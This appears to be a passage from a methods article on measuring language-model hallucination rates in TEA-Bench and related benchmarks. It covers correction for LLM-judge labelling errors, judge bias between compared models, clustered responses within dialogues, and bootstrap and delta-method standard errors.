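| GPT-4o-mini | No | 21.60 | 20.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Yes | 14.72 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 5.41 | −2.6 |

Correcting for labelling errors makes tools look more helpful, since both models' improvements grow by 45 per cent. But it also gives Qwen3-8B a negative hallucinated share, which is impossible. This happens because the correction assumes that the labeller wrongly flags 7.2 per cent of every model's sound responses, while Qwen3-8B's score is only 5.41. The 7.2 per cent is based on six errors, so the true figure could be as low as about 3 per cent. Even that is too high for Qwen3-8B with emotion-oriented users, where the measured share is 1.62 per cent. The false-alarm rate must therefore differ between models, or at least between settings. Qwen3-8B probably states few facts to these users, which leaves the labeller little to flag.

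Lee and colleagues also give a formula for the uncertainty of a corrected figure, which combines the sampling error of the test set with that of the human-labelled sample. For Qwen-plus with tools, the human-labelled sample alone gives the 33.1 per cent a margin of about 7 points either way. Only more human labels would narrow this part of the margin, however many dialogues are run. To use those labels efficiently, Lee and colleagues suggest first labelling about ten sound and ten faulty responses, then collecting more of whichever kind contributes most to the uncertainty.

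The correction works for the hallucinated share and the factual share because each is an average of labels over all responses. It doesn't work for the macro-averaged conditional rate, where errors in F change how much individual responses count and which dialogues are included. An evaluator can correct the ratio of averages by correcting the two shares separately and then dividing them. For Qwen-plus with tools, this lowers the ratio from 36.1 to 34.9 per cent.

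### When the labeller errs more on one model

Lee and colleagues' correction remains valid when hallucinations are rarer or more common than in the human-labelled sample, provided the judge's errors depend only on whether a response is sound. This condition can easily fail when two models are compared. Suppose both hallucinate in 20 per cent of their responses, and the judge wrongly flags 5 per cent of the sound ones. If the judge detects 90 per cent of the first model's hallucinations but only 60 per cent of the second's, the models score 22 and 16 per cent. The second model appears better only because the judge misses more of its hallucinations.

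TEA-Bench gives some reasons to expect such differences. A model that invents named cafés is easier to catch than one that invents vaguer details. Tools may also change the error rates, because the labeller has to search the tools' output for each detail. In the dialogues that Sui and colleagues selected for quality, the average tool result is about 29 times as long as the average message from the model. Their check gives one set of error rates for all models, with and without tools. If the 150 checked responses were spread evenly, each configuration would have about eight, far too few to estimate separate rates.

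*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a comparison between models can go badly wrong. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, and Mistral Large judged the answers. Gemma's true accuracy was known to be 4.8 points higher than Qwen's.

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
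| Raw judge labels | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Same correction for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Separate correction for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate for each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The raw labels put the wrong model ahead, with an interval that excluded the true value. Applying the same correction to both models made this worse. The correction formula divides by the judge's acceptance rate for correct answers minus its acceptance rate for wrong ones. That difference was 0.38 for Qwen but only 0.09 for Gemma, so the judge accepted Gemma's wrong answers almost as often as its correct ones. Correcting each model separately did not confidently favour the wrong model, but the interval was too wide to use.

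PPI++ averages the human labels for each model, then adjusts that average according to how the judge's scores on the remaining answers differ from its scores on the human-labelled ones. The adjustment gives a poor judge less influence. PPI++ was the only method to pick the right model, but it overstated the lead so much that its interval also missed the true value.

TEA-Bench's labeller is much better than this judge, with a difference of 0.69 between its detection and false-alarm rates. But Fiedler found a similar problem on mathematics questions, where the judge was more reliable and the two models were almost tied. Gemma was actually ahead by 0.3 points, but the raw labels put Qwen ahead by 4.6 points. When two models are close, even a moderate difference in the judge's error rates can produce an apparent winner.

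### When the list of claims changes

Claim-based scores have another source of error, because a model first has to extract the claims. Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same responses and got identical claim lists for fewer than half of them. Both the numerator and the denominator of a claim rate can therefore change from run to run.

Two of the researchers also audited the labels by independently judging 300 claims, half accepted and half rejected. They agreed that 24 of these were not really claims, but they agreed on whether the evidence supported a claim only 78 per cent of the time (kappa 0.50). Some of a judge's apparent errors may therefore be human errors.

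Where both people gave the same verdict, VeriScore was correct on 97 per cent of the claims it had accepted but only 65 per cent of those it had rejected. It therefore makes models look less accurate than they are. For the untrained model's biographies, it accepted about 35 per cent of claims. If 97 per cent of those and 35 per cent of the rejected ones were really supported, the true figure would be about 57 per cent. This estimate is rough because it leaves out the claims on which the two people disagreed and because the audited claims were not a random sample.

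The score also depends on the evidence used to check the claims. When Amatya and colleagues checked the biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 points for models that answered at length. Two of the trained models also went from scoring below the untrained model to scoring above it. Part of the fall comes from the narrower definition of support, because a claim can be true and well documented elsewhere but missing from the article.

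### Why responses are not independent

Even with perfect labels, a score would vary with the choice of dialogues. The *standard error* measures this variation, and a 95 per cent interval extends about two standard errors either side of the score. The usual formula for a rate p based on n responses is √(p(1 − p)/n). It assumes that the responses are independent, but errors often cluster within a dialogue.

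*Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher, 2025) presents AuthenHallu, a benchmark of 400 dialogues that people had with chatbots in 2023, each with two exchanges. Annotators found hallucinations in 251 of the 800 exchanges (31.4 per cent). These came from 163 dialogues, so 88 dialogues contained two hallucinated exchanges and 75 contained one.

| Hallucinated exchanges in the dialogue | Observed | Expected if independent |
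|---|---|---|
| None | 237 | 188 |
| One | 75 | 172 |
| Two | 88 | 39 |

Both exchanges were hallucinated more than twice as often as independence would predict. The correlation between them is the excess share of such dialogues divided by the variance of a single label:

(0.22 − 0.314²) / (0.314 × 0.686) = 0.56

The *design effect* is the factor by which this correlation increases the variance of the overall rate. For dialogues with m responses each, it is 1 + (m − 1) × correlation, or 1.56 here. The 800 exchanges therefore provide about as much information as 511 independent ones, and the standard error rises from 1.6 to 2.1 points.

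With the same correlation, dialogues of six responses would have a design effect of 3.8, and the standard error would almost double. TEA-Bench's correlation could be higher or lower. In AuthenHallu, some of the correlation probably comes from the subject, since 60 per cent of exchanges about mathematics and numbers contained hallucinations. Some may also come from the annotators, because a strict annotator would tend to mark both exchanges in a dialogue as hallucinated. Agreement between annotators was moderate (a kappa of 0.591).

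Evaluators often ignore this dependence. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing evaluations, cites Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) for the finding that standard errors can more than triple when the calculation accounts for related items. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a result by Messing that the standard errors reported in typical evaluations are 40 to 60 per cent too small, which means the true ones would be about 1.7 to 2.5 times as large.

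### Calculating the standard error

The simplest way to calculate the standard error of a macro-average is to treat each dialogue as one observation and divide the standard deviation of the dialogue scores by the square root of the number of dialogues. Correlation within a dialogue doesn't distort this standard error, because each dialogue contributes a single number.

The pooled rate needs more care, since both the number of hallucinated responses and the number of factual ones vary from dialogue to dialogue. The *delta method*, which Lee and colleagues use for their own ratio, approximates the effect of small changes in the top and bottom of a fraction. If R is the pooled rate, each dialogue has a residual of H − R × F, the number of hallucinated responses above or below what its F would lead us to expect. The standard error is then approximately:

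√(sum of squared residuals) / total F

Suppose a test set has 100 dialogues, half with two factual responses and half with six. Every factual response is hallucinated in ten dialogues of each kind, and none is in the rest. The pooled rate is 80 out of 400, or 20 per cent. The usual formula gives a standard error of 2 points. The delta method gives 4.5 points because it accounts for the clustering of hallucinations within dialogues and the differences in dialogue size.

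Another approach, the *bootstrap*, needs no formula. The evaluator draws dialogues at random from the test set, allowing repeats, until the sample is as large as the original set, then calculates the score. After several thousand rounds, the middle 95 per cent of the scores form the interval. With the four worked dialogues, one round might draw B, B, C and D, giving an average conditional rate of 16.7 per cent and a pooled rate of 4/17, or 23.5 per cent.

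The bootstrap must draw whole dialogues, since drawing single responses would break up the clusters. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* similarly draws each question together with all its paraphrases. For TEA-Bench, the safest approach would be to draw scenarios and keep both of a scenario's dialogues, one for each type of user. The bootstrap also accounts for variation in the number of dialogues with no factual response.

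### One or two facts per dialogue

When F is 1 or 2, a dialogue's conditional rate is mostly noise. If each factual response has a 12 per cent chance of being hallucinated, the rate has a standard deviation of 32 points in dialogues with one factual response and 11 points in dialogues with eight.

Suppose half of 162 dialogues have one factual response and half have seven, and the 12 per cent chance applies independently to each response. The standard error is then 1.9 points for the macro-average and 1.3 points for the pooled rate, both calculated from the same 648 labels. An evaluator using the macro-average therefore needs more dialogues for the same precision.

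### What 162 dialogues can distinguish

Sui and colleagues publish no standard errors, but we can calculate an upper limit for the standard error of the average. Each dialogue's conditional rate lies between 0 and 100 per cent, and for a given average the rates vary most when every dialogue scores either 0 or 100. For an average of 12 per cent over 162 independent dialogues, the upper limit is √(0.12 × 0.88 / 162), or about 2.6 points. The standard error would be lower if many dialogues had rates in between.

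The scores with tools don't show whether GPT-4.1-nano or Qwen3-14B is better. GPT-4.1-nano has a conditional rate of 11.69 per cent and Qwen3-14B has 12.45 per cent, a gap of 0.76 points, but the standard error of the difference could be as high as 3.6 points. Changing one label in a dialogue with a single factual response moves the average by 0.62 points, so two such changes could reverse the order.

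Tools lowered the conditional rate of all nine models, and for five of them the fall was more than twice its maximum standard error. Gemini-2.5-flash's rate fell by 44 points, about nine times the maximum standard error. Taken individually, the falls for GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-nano, Qwen3-next-80B and Qwen3-8B could be due to chance. The fall across all nine models is further evidence that tools reduce the measured rate, although these aren't nine independent tests because the models shared the same scenarios and labeller.

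Pairing makes a comparison more precise. Some scenarios are harder than others for every model, so the evaluator subtracts one model's score from the other's within each scenario and averages the differences, which cancels out the shared difficulty. Amatya and colleagues first measured a 2.72-point gain for a trained model. When they scored one model twice on 64 prompts, the results differed by 1.51 points, and the interval around that difference included 2.72, so chance could have produced the gain. They then scored both models together on the same 190 prompts and found a similar gain of 2.68 points, with an interval from 1.28 to 4.15, which made chance an unlikely explanation.

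Repeating each test also makes the score more precise, because a model's answers vary between runs. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives the example of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. The score of a model that solves half of them has a standard error of 4 percentage points. Comparing two models on the same problems, and averaging several attempts at each, can reduce the standard error of the comparison to between 1 and 2 points.

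Pairing dialogues by scenario would probably not show a real difference between GPT-4.1-nano and Qwen3-14B. At the maximum standard errors, their scores would need a correlation of about 0.99 across dialogues for the 0.76-point gap to be distinguishable from chance, and conversations that start from the same scenario diverge too much for that. Without pairing, detecting the gap would take about 14,000 dialogues per model. Even then, slightly more false alarms from the labeller on one model than on the other could produce the whole gap.
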